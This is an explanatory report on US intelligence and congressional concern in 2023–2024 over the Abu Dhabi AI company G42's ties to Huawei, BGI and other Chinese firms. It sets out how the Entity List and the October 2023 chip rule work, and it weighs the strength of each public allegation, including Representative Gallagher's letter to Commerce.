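# US government concern over G42's Chinese ties, 2023 to 2024

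## G42, its owners and the US export controls that applied to it

G42, formally Group 42 Holding, is an artificial intelligence company in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that the CIA and other US agencies had warned about the company's work with Huawei and other Chinese firms. In January 2024 Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider export controls on G42 and 13 linked companies. Much of the worry was about diversion, in which an approved buyer passes controlled goods or technology to a user or country that the US government has not approved.

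### The company in 2023

Sheikh Tahnoon founded G42 in 2018, according to The Wire China, a news site that covers Chinese business. He belongs to Abu Dhabi's ruling family and is a brother of the UAE's president. Mubadala, an Emirati sovereign wealth fund, took a stake in 2020 and as part of the deal transferred two technology businesses to G42, including the data centre operator Khazna. Silver Lake, a US private equity firm, bought a minority stake for $800 million in 2021, before the intelligence warnings became public.

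G42 worked in AI, biotechnology and mapping, and had extensive ties to the state beyond its chairman. The Washington Institute, a US think tank on Middle East policy, describes G42 as essentially the arm that carries out the UAE's national AI strategy, which aims to make the country a world leader in AI by 2031. G42 also had a joint venture with the state oil company, ADNOC. Its data-analysis subsidiary, Presight, listed its shares in Abu Dhabi in March 2023.

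Several American technology companies, including Dell, partnered with G42. Microsoft signed an agreement in April 2023 to explore work on the UAE's "digital transformation". In July, Cerebras, a California chip designer, agreed to build AI supercomputers with G42, beginning with a deployment worth about $100 million. On 18 October, OpenAI announced that G42 would deploy OpenAI's technology in the UAE and the wider Middle East. Cerebras was supplying machines, which export officials can count and license, while OpenAI was offering the use of its models, which the US chip controls of the time did not cover.

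Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that has studied G42 extensively, told The Wire China that any deal giving the company capabilities, resources or data deserved scrutiny. He wondered whether the same capability might serve both the business and Emirati intelligence. In response to the site's questions, G42 said that it worked with partners who shared its values and that it developed AI responsibly.

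Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, attended college and graduate school in the United States and became chief technology officer of MicroStrategy, a listed software company in Virginia. In 2015 he took over Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati cyber firm DarkMatter (unrelated to the Pegasus spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group). Citing Reuters, The Wire China reports that DarkMatter recruited former US intelligence officials to build a surveillance system, and that critics of the Emirati government later became its targets. Xiao gave up his US citizenship for Emirati citizenship, the Washington Institute reports.

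The CIA compiled a profile of him. Most of his public career relates to surveillance by the Emirati state rather than to China, although Pegasus agreed in 2017 to develop smart-city technology with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker.

### Earlier disputes over China

US officials were already unhappy with the UAE's dealings with China when they turned their attention to G42. In 2019 the Emirati telecoms operator Etisalat contracted with Huawei to build 5G towers, and both the Trump and Biden administrations objected. According to the Washington Institute, they argued that Chinese firms could spy on American organisations working within the same networks. Few officials in the region agreed. The UAE's minister for AI dismissed the argument and pointed to safeguards his government was setting up.

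The dispute over Khalifa Port in Abu Dhabi did more damage. In 2021 US authorities said China was building a military facility there, a few miles from US forces at al-Dhafra Air Base. Emirati officials insisted it was civilian and said they had stopped the work that year. By then the UAE was negotiating to buy F-35 fighter jets, MQ-9 drones and billions of dollars' worth of precision munitions from the United States, and the dispute helped derail the talks.

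Emirati leaders had economic reasons for keeping ties with both the United States and China. China was the UAE's largest trading partner, with non-oil trade above $70 billion in 2022 by Emirati figures. That year, a diplomatic adviser to the president said the country had no interest in choosing between great powers. The UAE was also the region's largest hub for Chinese businesses, and about 60 per cent of Chinese trade bound for the Middle East and North Africa passed through it. Its role as a hub would give a licensing officer reason to consider the risk of diversion, whoever the buyer was.

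### How a company gets onto the Entity List, and off it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. It publishes the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which nobody may send US-controlled goods, software or technology without a government licence for that particular export. Officials can refuse a licence or attach conditions to it. Besides shipments from the United States, the Export Administration Regulations cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and some products made abroad.

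Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the End-User Review Committee decides which companies to list. Its members represent the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury, with Commerce as chair. Any of these agencies may propose a listing. Congress has no seat on the committee, so Gallagher's Select Committee could investigate a company and recommend listing it, but could not bring the listing to a vote.

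Section 744.11 of the regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, sets the standard of evidence. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organisation has taken part, is taking part or poses a significant risk of taking part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. BIS added provisions on high-risk addresses to the section during 2024, but the test was already in place. BIS's *Additions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024), in effect from 23 February of that year, states it in the same terms.

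This is a much lower bar than proof of an offence. An official has to be able to point to particular facts, but those facts may support a forecast, and nothing in section 744.11 obliges the committee to publish them. The section gives five examples of conduct that can justify a listing:

- supporting terrorism;
- strengthening the armed forces of a state that the US government has designated a sponsor of terrorism;
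- supplying or servicing conventional weapons against US interests;
- obstructing an end-use check, in which US officials verify what became of an exported item;
- behaving in a way that poses a risk of breaking the export regulations.

None of the five examples mentions China. Diversion to a Chinese military user would fit the last one most easily, though the examples are only illustrative and a case could rest on the general test alone. Under the example about end-use checks, the committee may treat a company as a significant risk if its host government persistently fails to cooperate with the checks, even where the circumstances are outside the company's control. The UAE's national security adviser chaired G42, so it would have been hard to separate the company from its host government.

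The committee votes within 30 days after the chair circulates a proposal, unless the members unanimously agree to wait. It can add a name by majority vote. An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. A dispute over G42 could plausibly have reached the President, given who the company's chairman was and that US forces used a base in his country. The committee can also have BIS impose a requirement by individual letter instead of changing the public list. A company's absence from the list therefore does not prove that every exporter is free to supply it.

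Once a company is on the list, exporters need a licence for any item specified in its entry whenever the company is a party to the transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security allows them almost no licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship without applying. Each entry also sets out how officials will judge applications. The Bureau says the most common policy is a presumption of denial, under which officials start from refusal and the applicant has to persuade them to approve the export. A listing does not by itself freeze assets or forbid investment, so Silver Lake could have kept its shares.

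In January 2024, listing a company did not automatically restrict the rest of its corporate group. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated a listed company's parent, subsidiaries and sister companies as legally distinct from it, so a request aimed at G42's affiliates (companies linked to it by ownership, management or history) had to name each one. BIS (2025) later replaced that standard with an "Affiliates Rule". It then suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, and the rule was due to return the next day unless BIS extended the suspension, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule*.

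Removing a company from the list is harder than adding one because removal requires a unanimous committee vote. The company sends its reasons to the committee's chair, who passes the request to every member agency, and the same deadlines apply. A single department can block removal unless another escalates the matter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may remove a company that has stopped the conduct that led to its listing and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk. The committee's decision is final and cannot be appealed under the regulations' ordinary procedure. According to BIS, the committee also reviews the whole list every year and considers whether to add or remove affiliates of listed companies.

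### The October 2023 chip rule

US export controls already applied to some sales to G42 without the company being listed. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries. The rule was published in the Federal Register on 25 October and took effect on 17 November.

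Preventing diversion to China was a main reason for the extension. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it wanted to obstruct routes through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties" to China. That description fits the UAE well, although the passage does not name any third country. The bureau also cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China.

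The rule covered the UAE because of how the regulations group countries. It applied to destinations in group D:1, D:4 or D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6, two groups that receive more favourable treatment. The UAE was in D:4, the group for missile technology concerns. The November 2024 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* still shows the country outside both A groups. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has since moved the UAE from D:3 and D:4 to A:5, so this paragraph describes the position in 2023 and 2024.

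Two numbers decide whether the rule's strictest tier covers a chip. "Total processing performance" measures computing speed, and "performance density" relates that speed to the chip's size. The first replaced an earlier measure that multiplied bits by trillions of operations per second. The tier covers any chip with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if its performance density is 5.92 or more. BIS added the density test because buyers could otherwise have got the same power by combining more, smaller chips. Export Compliance Daily reported that, according to officials, the test would bring Nvidia's A800 and H800 under the controls. Nvidia had developed both chips to comply with the 2022 limits. Computers that contain a covered chip also need a licence.

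The rule told officials to presume approval for applications from the UAE. They were to presume denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. G42 had its headquarters in Abu Dhabi, so on paper the presumption of approval applied to it. In practice, the rule let the government review each sale beforehand and ask who would use the chips, set conditions or refuse.

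The rule still largely allowed Chinese customers to rent computing time over the internet from a data centre in Abu Dhabi, because they never took delivery of a chip. BIS knew of the problem and asked cloud companies and others to comment on possible further rules, including a requirement to identify customers.

### One chip and one server

Suppose a US supplier has two orders from G42 in January 2024. One is for Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip used to train AI models, and the other is for an ordinary office server with no advanced AI chip. The H800 is a reduced version of the H100, so a rule that covers the H800 also covers the H100.

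| Order | G42 not on the Entity List | G42 on the list, with an entry covering all items under the regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Licence needed; presumption of approval | Licence needed; most commonly a presumption of denial |
| Office server | Outside the chip rule; no licence unless some other control applies | Licence needed; most commonly a presumption of denial |

G42 was not on the list in January 2024, so the middle column describes its actual position. The H100 supplier has to apply for a licence in either case. The October 2023 rule's licence exception for some advanced chips excludes data-centre chips in the strictest tier. A listing would mainly have changed the likely outcome of the supplier's application from approval to refusal. It would also have created a licence requirement for the server, laptops, spare parts and much routine software, which normally didn't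 need one.

If the committee instead listed only G42, and its subsidiary Presight placed the orders, the server could go to Presight without a licence under the standard of the time. This would hold only if G42 was not a party to the sale and no other control applied. The H100 would still need a licence because the chip rule depended on the destination country.

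## What US intelligence agencies feared, and the evidence made public

The public knew little about G42's work with Chinese companies until 27 November 2023, when the New York Times published Mazzetti and Wong's *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant’s Ties to China* (2023). According to the article, US intelligence agencies' warnings about G42's work with Huawei and other Chinese companies had until then circulated in classified channels. US officials believed G42 was hiding the extent of that work. They feared that advanced American technology and the genetic data of millions of Americans and others could reach Chinese companies or the Chinese government through G42.

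Mazzetti and Wong interviewed American officials, technology analysts and business executives, some of whom would speak only anonymously because the diplomacy over G42 was delicate. The article is best sourced on that diplomacy, with a dozen people describing the Biden administration's pressure on the Emiratis. For the warning about genetic data, the reporters cite two officials familiar with the intelligence reports. Kathleen Waters, a National Security Council spokeswoman, spoke on the record but declined to discuss G42, referring only to "strong concerns" about China's efforts to gain military and intelligence advantages from sensitive US technology and data.

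The Times reported that the conclusions of the CIA's classified profile of Xiao, G42's chief executive, were unclear. The agency's interest in him does not prove that it had found wrongdoing. It was also unclear whether US officials had shared their worries with G42's American partners. Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, told the Times that the concerns surprised him and that no official had raised them with his company. Besides its deal with G42, Cerebras had contracts with the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Energy. If officials had proof that G42 was passing on American hardware, it is odd that they did not tell such a supplier, although they may have been protecting their sources.

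Much of the argument about G42 conflates claims of very different strength. A commercial tie is a contract, a shareholding or a purchase of equipment. A company has the capacity to divert if it holds something China wants and has a way to pass it on. Proving diversion requires evidence that a particular item or set of data reached a user the US government had not approved. Companies in almost every industry have commercial ties to China, and Mazzetti and Wong stress that intelligence agencies find it hard to tell whether such a company also has links to China's military or security services.

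### Technology: Huawei in G42's infrastructure

US intelligence agencies mainly feared that American chips, AI models or expertise would pass from US suppliers through G42 to Huawei or the Chinese state. According to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of July 2026, US intelligence believed that Beijing was trying to use its relationship with G42 to gain access to American technology and AI research. This belief was about Beijing's aims, so it could be true even if G42 never cooperated.

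Huawei's presence at G42 is well documented. US officials told the Times that Chinese companies, including Huawei, had helped build G42's "stack", the infrastructure its services run on. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior G42 executive, more or less confirmed this, saying without naming Huawei that the company was moving away from a "legacy technology supplier, which included Chinese hardware". Huawei engineers moved freely through Abu Dhabi's most sensitive technology sites while designing large AI training centres, according to *A Spymaster Sheikh Controls a $1.5 Trillion Fortune*, a later WIRED feature. G42 eventually removed $150 million worth of Huawei equipment, according to another summary of the Journal's report, Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American*.

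Washington worried about technology flowing from the UAE to China. Buying Huawei servers moves goods the other way, but the equipment can bring access to American technology. An engineer who maintains a Huawei rack may be able to examine the American machines beside it, and a compromised network device could copy the data passing through it. According to Fortune (2024), US officials allege that Huawei has ties to China's military and that its devices expose customers to Chinese espionage. Huawei has long denied both allegations. Its role at G42 therefore establishes a commercial tie and makes it plausible that technology could be diverted to China. Mazzetti and Wong identify no American chip or AI model that reached China this way.

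The public record also includes the 2017 agreement between Huawei and Pegasus, the company Xiao ran before G42. Mazzetti and Wong say it covered surveillance technology for police forces, while The Wire China calls it smart-city and public-safety technology. The two descriptions probably cover much the same products. G42 did not yet exist, so the agreement is evidence of Xiao's history with Huawei, not of any transfer by G42.

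Corporate records show that the connections continued. Pegasus had opened a Beijing subsidiary in 2015 with Xiao as executive director, though The Wire China could not establish what the subsidiary did. G42 later opened two Chinese subsidiaries, both run by Zhang Xiaoping, G42's chief investment officer. Zhang had been chief operating officer of Yitu Technology, a Chinese AI company that the US government sanctioned in 2019 for allegedly aiding the surveillance and oppression of Uyghurs. The general manager of one G42 subsidiary was also supervisor of Pegasus's Beijing company. These relationships are legal and public. They gave G42 people and offices in China through which technology could have been transferred, but the records do not show that any was.

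In 2023 the CIA sent Jonny Gannon, a veteran officer, to Abu Dhabi under diplomatic cover to find better evidence about G42's leadership, security practices and Chinese connections, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, which also draws on the Journal. Nasha Niva adds that US intelligence sometimes found facts that contradicted Xiao's promises, and that Gannon would then informally tell Xiao or the Emirati authorities, after which the problem would soon disappear.

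Drawing on the same Journal report, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times claimed in *无孔不入的间谍！美国媒体这篇报道，应引起警觉* (2026) that American spies had been unable to confirm anything beyond ordinary business between G42 and China. That is hard to reconcile with the contradictions in Nasha Niva's account, unless those contradictions also concerned ordinary business. They may have, because Xiao had promised to break with Chinese partners and could have broken that promise by keeping a supplier, without diverting anything. None of these summaries specifies what the CIA found.

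### The missile report of October 2025

The Financial Times reported a much more serious allegation on 25 October 2025, almost two years after the Times article. It said US spy agencies had obtained intelligence in 2022 that G42 had provided technology to Huawei, and that China had used the technology to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles, which fighter jets fire at other aircraft. US officials believed the longer range would give Chinese pilots more time to target American fighters in a war over Taiwan, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*.

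The newspaper had more sources for the general claim than for the details. The figures below come from Middle East Eye and from India.com's summary, *Big Expose* (2025).

| Claim | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| G42 technology went to China, which used it to extend the range of its missiles | Six |
| The technology went to Huawei | Two |
| The missiles were the PL-15 and PL-17 | Two |
| The technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight | Two |

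Each of the three specific claims rests on a pair of sources, who could be the same two people each time. All the sources were describing unpublished intelligence, and if several of them saw the same report, their accounts do not independently confirm it. *Big Expose* notes that some US officials were more cautious about the intelligence than others.

It is also unclear exactly what G42 is supposed to have supplied. The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech that Pakistan used* (2025) says that G42 had expanded into geospatial, aeronautical and satellite technology. Software from these fields can be dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. For example, a program that finds an efficient flight path for a drone might be adapted for a missile, so it matters what G42 knew. US officials debated whether the company realised that its technology would help the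 Chinese military, and the Financial Times could not establish whether it had.

The transfer also would not explain how China came to have these weapons. The Week, citing the Financial Times, quotes a former senior CIA expert on the Chinese military as saying that China's defence industry spent the 2010s building missiles that "leapfrogged their US equivalents" in range. G42 was founded only in 2018, so if the intelligence is right, it helped improve missiles that were already formidable.

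Middle East Eye reports that the UAE may not have broken any law. That would depend partly on where the technology came from. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, so anyone who sent it US-controlled software without a licence would have violated the export regulations. If G42 developed the software without controlled American technology, the regulations might not have applied, in which case the transfer would have been a military problem for the United States but not legally a diversion.

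Senate Banking Democrats write in *American National Security for Sale* (2026) that intelligence officials reportedly caught G42 providing "U.S. technology" that improved Chinese missiles. They cite the Financial Times, but the summaries of its report describe the technology as G42's or the UAE's. *Big Expose* comes closest to supporting the Democrats' claim, mentioning an American fear that the PL-15 might contain Western technology.

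G42 rejected the report, calling its claims "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent", according to The Week. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, urged the Trump administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE, but its *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China Should Throw Sand* (2025) describes G42's involvement as unconfirmed.

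Of the public allegations about technology, this one comes closest to describing a completed transfer, with a named recipient and a military use. It may also explain why officials were so alarmed in 2023, when the evidence they discussed with reporters was mainly about business relationships. "Intel was flashing red," one former official told the Financial Times. But the allegation comes from unnamed people, and the public cannot check the intelligence or identify the software.

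### Genetic data: BGI and the Nevada tests

The two officials who spoke to the Times about genetic data said intelligence reports had warned that G42's Chinese partners might pass such data to the Chinese government. BGI Genomics, a Chinese biotechnology company, was the partner with the most obvious use for it. In 2020 G42 announced that it would set up a Covid detection laboratory with BGI, and it helped distribute BGI's tests. G42 also worked with the Chinese drug company Sinopharm on a vaccine trial and later on manufacturing the vaccine in Abu Dhabi.

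The UAE gave Nevada tens of thousands of these tests. According to the Associated Press, US officials told the state not to hand them out because they feared the gift might be a Chinese ploy to collect Americans' genetic data. Mazzetti and Wong repeat that report. The donation and the warning are on the public record, but officials only suspected a ploy.

A Covid test looks for genetic material from the virus, but the swab also picks up some of the patient's own cells, so a laboratory that kept the sample could in principle sequence the patient's DNA. For the Chinese government to benefit, somebody would have had to obtain the samples, sequence them and send the results to China. Supplying a test kit does none of this, and no published evidence shows that it happened to anyone in Nevada. Tens of thousands of tests also could not yield data on millions of people, so the officials must have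 had some larger source in mind, which they did not name.

G42's genome-sequencing programme would be a richer source, because such programmes collect DNA deliberately and in far more detail. Mazzetti and Wong list it among the company's activities but do not report whose genomes it holds or whether any of the data left the UAE.

In March 2023 the Commerce Department added three BGI subsidiaries to the Entity List, saying that their collection and analysis of genetic data posed "a significant risk of contributing to monitoring and surveillance" by the Chinese government. The listing strengthens the case that BGI was a dangerous partner for a company holding sensitive health data. But a risk was enough for a listing, so it does not prove that BGI had already handed anything over. Nor does it establish that G42 gave BGI any Americans' data. The known dealings between G42 and BGI date from 2020,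 before the Department listed those subsidiaries.

### Surveillance: Presight and ToTok

Presight AI, the G42 subsidiary that listed its shares in 2023, sells surveillance technology to police forces around the world. US officials told the Times that intelligence agencies had scrutinised the company, whose range included software nearly identical to products popular with Chinese police. The officials did not say what the agencies had found.

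Presight's connections with China are easier to document. Before its listing, it agreed to work on AI and data analysis with the Singapore arm of Tongdun Technology, a Chinese firm, according to The Wire China. Its chief technology officer, Zhou Xiaodong, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and, like Xiao, had worked at MicroStrategy and Pegasus. Presight also had contracts with the UAE government, the Maldives police, and Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan.

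The software may be similar because Presight licensed Chinese code, hired engineers who had built such systems, or copied features that police customers liked. In each case, technology or expertise would mostly have moved from China to the UAE. For data or technology to leak to China, Chinese suppliers would need access to Presight's customer data or to American components in its systems. No official has publicly described such access.

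US intelligence agencies did reach a finding about ToTok, a messaging app popular in the UAE, but it concerned the Emirati government. In 2019 they identified the app as a tool the government used to track users' movements and conversations. Pax AI, a company that Xiao ran, stored the data, according to a US intelligence assessment that year. Company representatives denied that the app was a spying tool when the Times investigated it in 2019.

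The Wire China reports that Chinese engineers helped create ToTok, and that ToTok's own executives said it used technology from Beijing Yeecall, a chat-app company founded by two former Huawei executives. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab told the Times that G42 seemed to have absorbed staff and assets from YeeCall to create ToTok. In his view, the app's encryption did not stop G42 from reading users' conversations, so it could have supplied Emirati intelligence with a huge amount of data.

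ToTok is good evidence that companies linked to Xiao could collect sensitive data on a large scale and had close Chinese collaborators. Together, these facts suggest that the companies could have diverted data to China, but neither Marczak nor the 2019 assessment, as the Times describes it, claims that ToTok's data went to Beijing.

### Money: the ByteDance stake

G42 bought about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Mazzetti and Wong, citing Bloomberg, date the purchase to early 2023. The Wire China traced the holding to 42X Fund, G42's $10 billion investment fund. A former executive of the Chinese retailer JD.com led the fund's Shanghai office, and the fund also invested in a JD.com subsidiary that sells industrial products. G42 had been investing in Chinese firms since at least 2019, when it backed HeyGears, a 3D-printing company with operations in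 California. Xiao was vice-chairman of HeyGears.

Only money would pass to China in the ByteDance deal, and possibly not to ByteDance itself, since a buyer can buy shares from an existing investor. ByteDance was worth well over $100 billion, so G42's stake was less than 0.1 per cent and would have given it no meaningful control. The US export controls on chips and software did not prohibit an Emirati fund from buying shares in a Chinese company.

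American officials could still reasonably care about the investment, because it gave G42 a financial interest in the success of a large Chinese AI developer while G42 was seeking American AI hardware. HeyGears is arguably the closer relationship, because Xiao held a position in the company as well as investing G42's money in it. Both ties are commercial, and neither is evidence that G42 shared any technology with the companies it invested in.

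### G42's replies in November 2023

G42 declined to let the Times interview Xiao and did not answer its questions about particular Chinese partners. Al Kaissi's statement focused on the company's plans to replace equipment. He said G42 had begun talks with Microsoft in late 2022 about replacing its infrastructure, and decided in 2023 to turn to American companies, including Cerebras and Nvidia, to upgrade a supercomputer. He also said that G42's operations and licensed technologies "remain in full compliance" with US regulations. If his dates are right, G42 had started looking for alternatives before the Times article appeared, though by then the US government had been pressing it privately for months.

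Xiao spoke at the Fortune Global Forum in Abu Dhabi two days after the article came out. He said he had seen the story but had not "finished reading" it, Gordon (2023) reports in *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*. He said that G42 prevented sensitive information from leaking through its data-centre link with the United States and was accountable for protecting any data that American partners shared. When G42 sent Arabic data to supercomputers in California for processing, he said, "there is no data leakage", according to The Circuit's *G42 CEO hits back at allegations*.

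That example concerns Emirati data going to America, whereas US officials were worried about American technology and data going to China. Xiao came closer to their concern when he discussed G42's own customers. He said a vendor loses control of a product once a customer has it, and "cannot be held accountable" for how the customer uses it. This is a fair description of the difficulty, and it applies to American chipmakers as much as to G42. But it would have done little to reassure an export official, who had to decide before a sale whether the buyer could be trusted with the product.

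## The January 2024 letter to the Commerce Department and G42's denial

On 3 January 2024, five weeks after the Times article, Mike Gallagher wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about G42. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) published his letter on 9 January. The letterhead lists members of both parties, and The New York Times' *U.S. Lawmakers Push to Consider Trade Limits With A.I. Company* attributed the letter to the "bipartisan" committee, but only Gallagher signed it. Committee chairmen often write alone, so his lone signature does not show whether the Democrats agreed with his accusations.

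### What Gallagher asked for

Gallagher asked Commerce to investigate "possible export control risks" at G42 and to examine closely whether G42 and 13 other companies "warrant inclusion" on the Entity List. If officials decided that any of them did not, he wanted a detailed explanation by 2 February.

Gallagher asked the Commerce Department to consider listing G42, as AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024) and Export Compliance Daily correctly reported. Cabral's *Abu Dhabi's G42 dismisses 'unfounded and irresponsible' report on alleged China ties*, published in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, overstated the request by reporting that Gallagher had urged Washington to add G42 and its affiliates to the list.

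The mistake is understandable, because Gallagher plainly wanted restrictions. He complained that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had "failed to place any restrictions" on G42, and he asked for reasons only where Commerce decided against a listing. He gave Commerce 30 days, which is also how long the End-User Review Committee has to vote on a proposal, but a letter from Congress does not trigger the committee's deadline. The only authority he cited was the Select Committee's power to investigate and recommend.

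### The 13 companies

Gallagher called the 13 companies "subsidiaries and affiliates" of G42 but did not group them. The grouping below is based on the letter and earlier news reports.

| Link to G42 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Subsidiary | G42 Shanghai Investment; Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence; Presight AI |
| Beijing branch of the company Xiao ran before G42 | Pegasus Technology (Beijing) |
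| Recipient of G42 investment | Guangzhou Heygears Technology |
| Source of technology for the ToTok app | Beijing Yeecall Interactive Network Technology |
| Carries the DarkMatter name | Five companies, in Guangzhou, Hong Kong, Beijing, Shenzhen and Chengdu |
| Not explained in the letter | Hayat BioTech; Beijing Qingzi Future Network Technology |

Gallagher gave no individual reason for six of the 13. G42 Shanghai Investment, Presight, Hayat BioTech, Qingzi, Heygears and Yeecall appear only in the list. The Select Committee may have had reasons in its files, but BIS would have needed "specific and articulable facts" to justify each listing, and the letter contained none for these six.

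Ten of the names include a Chinese city. US rules already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to companies in China, so listing those ten would mainly have cut off their access to ordinary goods and software. A listing would have affected G42 and its Abu Dhabi subsidiaries much more, because they could still expect approval to buy chips.

It is unclear whether the five DarkMatter companies belong to the Emirati cyber firm of that name. Gallagher appears to treat them as its branches, and an agency report carried by Space War described them that way. But *Government funds support China's Dark Matter AI*, published by the Asian private equity trade publication AVCJ, profiles a Chinese company, DMAI, that is "also known as Dark Matter AI" and has no evident connection with the Emirates. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist whom Gallagher discusses later in the letter, founded DMAI in 2017.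 It sells AI products for education, healthcare and retail. In 2022 it raised 500 million yuan ($75 million) from five state-backed investors, most of them with Guangzhou in their names. The article mentions no Emirati investor.

The first DarkMatter company on Gallagher's list is "DarkMatter AI Technology (Guangzhou)", and he describes Zhu as one of DarkMatter's lead research collaborators. The name, city and scientist all fit DMAI, so he may have confused two unrelated companies, although settling this would require the firms' registration records. If he did, as many as five of the 13 names had no established link to G42.

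### Xiao's companies and the risk to American suppliers

Gallagher first alleges that Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, "operates and is affiliated with" a large network of Emirati and Chinese companies. He says these companies develop dual-use technologies and materially support human rights abuses and military-civil fusion, China's policy of putting civilian companies and research to military use. He cites "documents reviewed by the Committee", which the committee did not release with the letter. His one example, Xiao's post at Pegasus's Beijing subsidiary, comes from The Wire China, which could not establish what the subsidiary did.

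He also writes that the State Department "has taken action against DarkMatter". The action he describes is fining former American employees for breaking arms export law, and he does not connect their offences with China.

Gallagher then warns that without restrictions, hardware and software from G42's American partners, including Microsoft and Dell, are "at significant risk for diversion" to G42's affiliates in China. His wording resembles the legal test for a listing, so he was entitled to argue from risk, and G42's Chinese offices and shared executives support that argument. He does not report any actual diversion. He also does not back up his opening claim that G42 "works extensively" with China's military and intelligence services, since he names no military unit or intelligence agency that dealt with the company.

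### BGI, Huawei and computing power

The officials who spoke to the Times feared that G42 would pass on genetic data, while Gallagher assumes that BGI already has the data but lacks the means to analyse it. He argues that G42 would provide the "much-needed analytical capacity". Similarly, he says Huawei could get advanced hardware and cloud computing through G42 despite the controls it faces.

This is probably the letter's best technical argument, because the October 2023 chip rule had left the rental of computing time largely unrestricted. Adding G42 to the Entity List would have made it harder for the company to buy more machines, but would not by itself have stopped it from renting out the ones it had.

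The evidence that G42 was providing such a service is thin. Gallagher writes that G42 "maintains active relationships" with both companies but cites no contract or date. Five of his letter's six footnotes cite news reports, and the other cites a research paper. The first footnote is to the November Times article, which is the most likely source for his claim about Huawei. The letter therefore does not independently corroborate the Times, and the newspaper's later report on the letter added no new support for its original account.

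Gallagher's case against BGI is stronger. He cites CNN's report that Commerce listed three BGI subsidiaries. The Defense Department had also blacklisted BGI Genomics as a Chinese military entity, according to the Washington Institute's *G42 and the China-UAE-US Triangle*. But he also says that BGI has collected data from American citizens, "to include millions of pregnant women". The headline of the Reuters investigation he cites refers to "millions of women" without calling them Americans.

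### Petuum, MBZUAI and Eric Xing

Gallagher then turns to research links, many of which involve Eric Xing, president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a graduate university in Abu Dhabi. Xing is also a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and the founder and chairman of the software company Petuum, according to the Milken Institute's *Eric Xing*.

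Gallagher says, without giving a source, that G42 signed a research partnership with Petuum in June 2023. Petuum (2022) announced a partnership with Inception, G42's research subsidiary, on 6 June 2022, so either they signed a second deal a year later or he had the wrong year. Under the announced deal, Inception's engineers would use Petuum's platform to build and run AI services, including an Arabic language product. This gave a G42 subsidiary access to American software, which is relevant to export controls, but the deal looks more like a software sale than a research partnership. Gallagher adds that the Chinese company Tencent was an early investor in Petuum and runs laboratories with Huawei. He presents no evidence that Petuum's technology reached Tencent or Huawei.

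He also writes that Xing and Xiao hold "executive leadership positions together" at MBZUAI. Xing runs the university, but MBZUAI's fact book for 2022–23 lists Xiao as a trustee, which was an oversight role rather than an executive one.

To show that the university wanted closer ties with China, Gallagher quotes an article by its chairman, Al Jaber, in Chinese state media without giving its date. Al Jaber wrote the article, *China and the UAE put artificial intelligence at the global forefront* (2019), for Global Times the day after the university's launch, more than four years before the letter. In it, he announced the new institution to Chinese readers and named its Chinese advisers, including the Tsinghua computer scientist Andrew Yao. Yao has had no involvement since 2020, according to *Letter to Peter Mattis Jamestown Foundation* (Xing, 2024).

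The more serious allegation is that MBZUAI has extensive relationships with military end-users and with Chinese universities under US export controls. Gallagher cites no source for it, but the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, later made a similar case. Its *MBZUAI Partners With US Tech, Collaborates With PLA Scientists* describes research collaborations, some on subjects with military applications, with scientists from institutions affiliated with the People's Liberation Army.

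Xing's letter answered Jamestown's first article on MBZUAI, not Gallagher. He called the article's argument "guilt-by-association". He wrote that the university had bought its chips legally, that its students had the same kind of access to them as foreign students at American universities, and that US government grants supported only his work at Carnegie Mellon. In MBZUAI's *Q&A with Eric Xing* (2024), he added that he had never dealt with Chinese officials or state-owned companies about the university's management, partners or sponsors, and warned that researchers could come under suspicion because of their ethnicity or national origin. His warning has some force because 25 of the university's 77 faculty members came from mainland China, according to ChinaTalk's *Silicon Oasis*.

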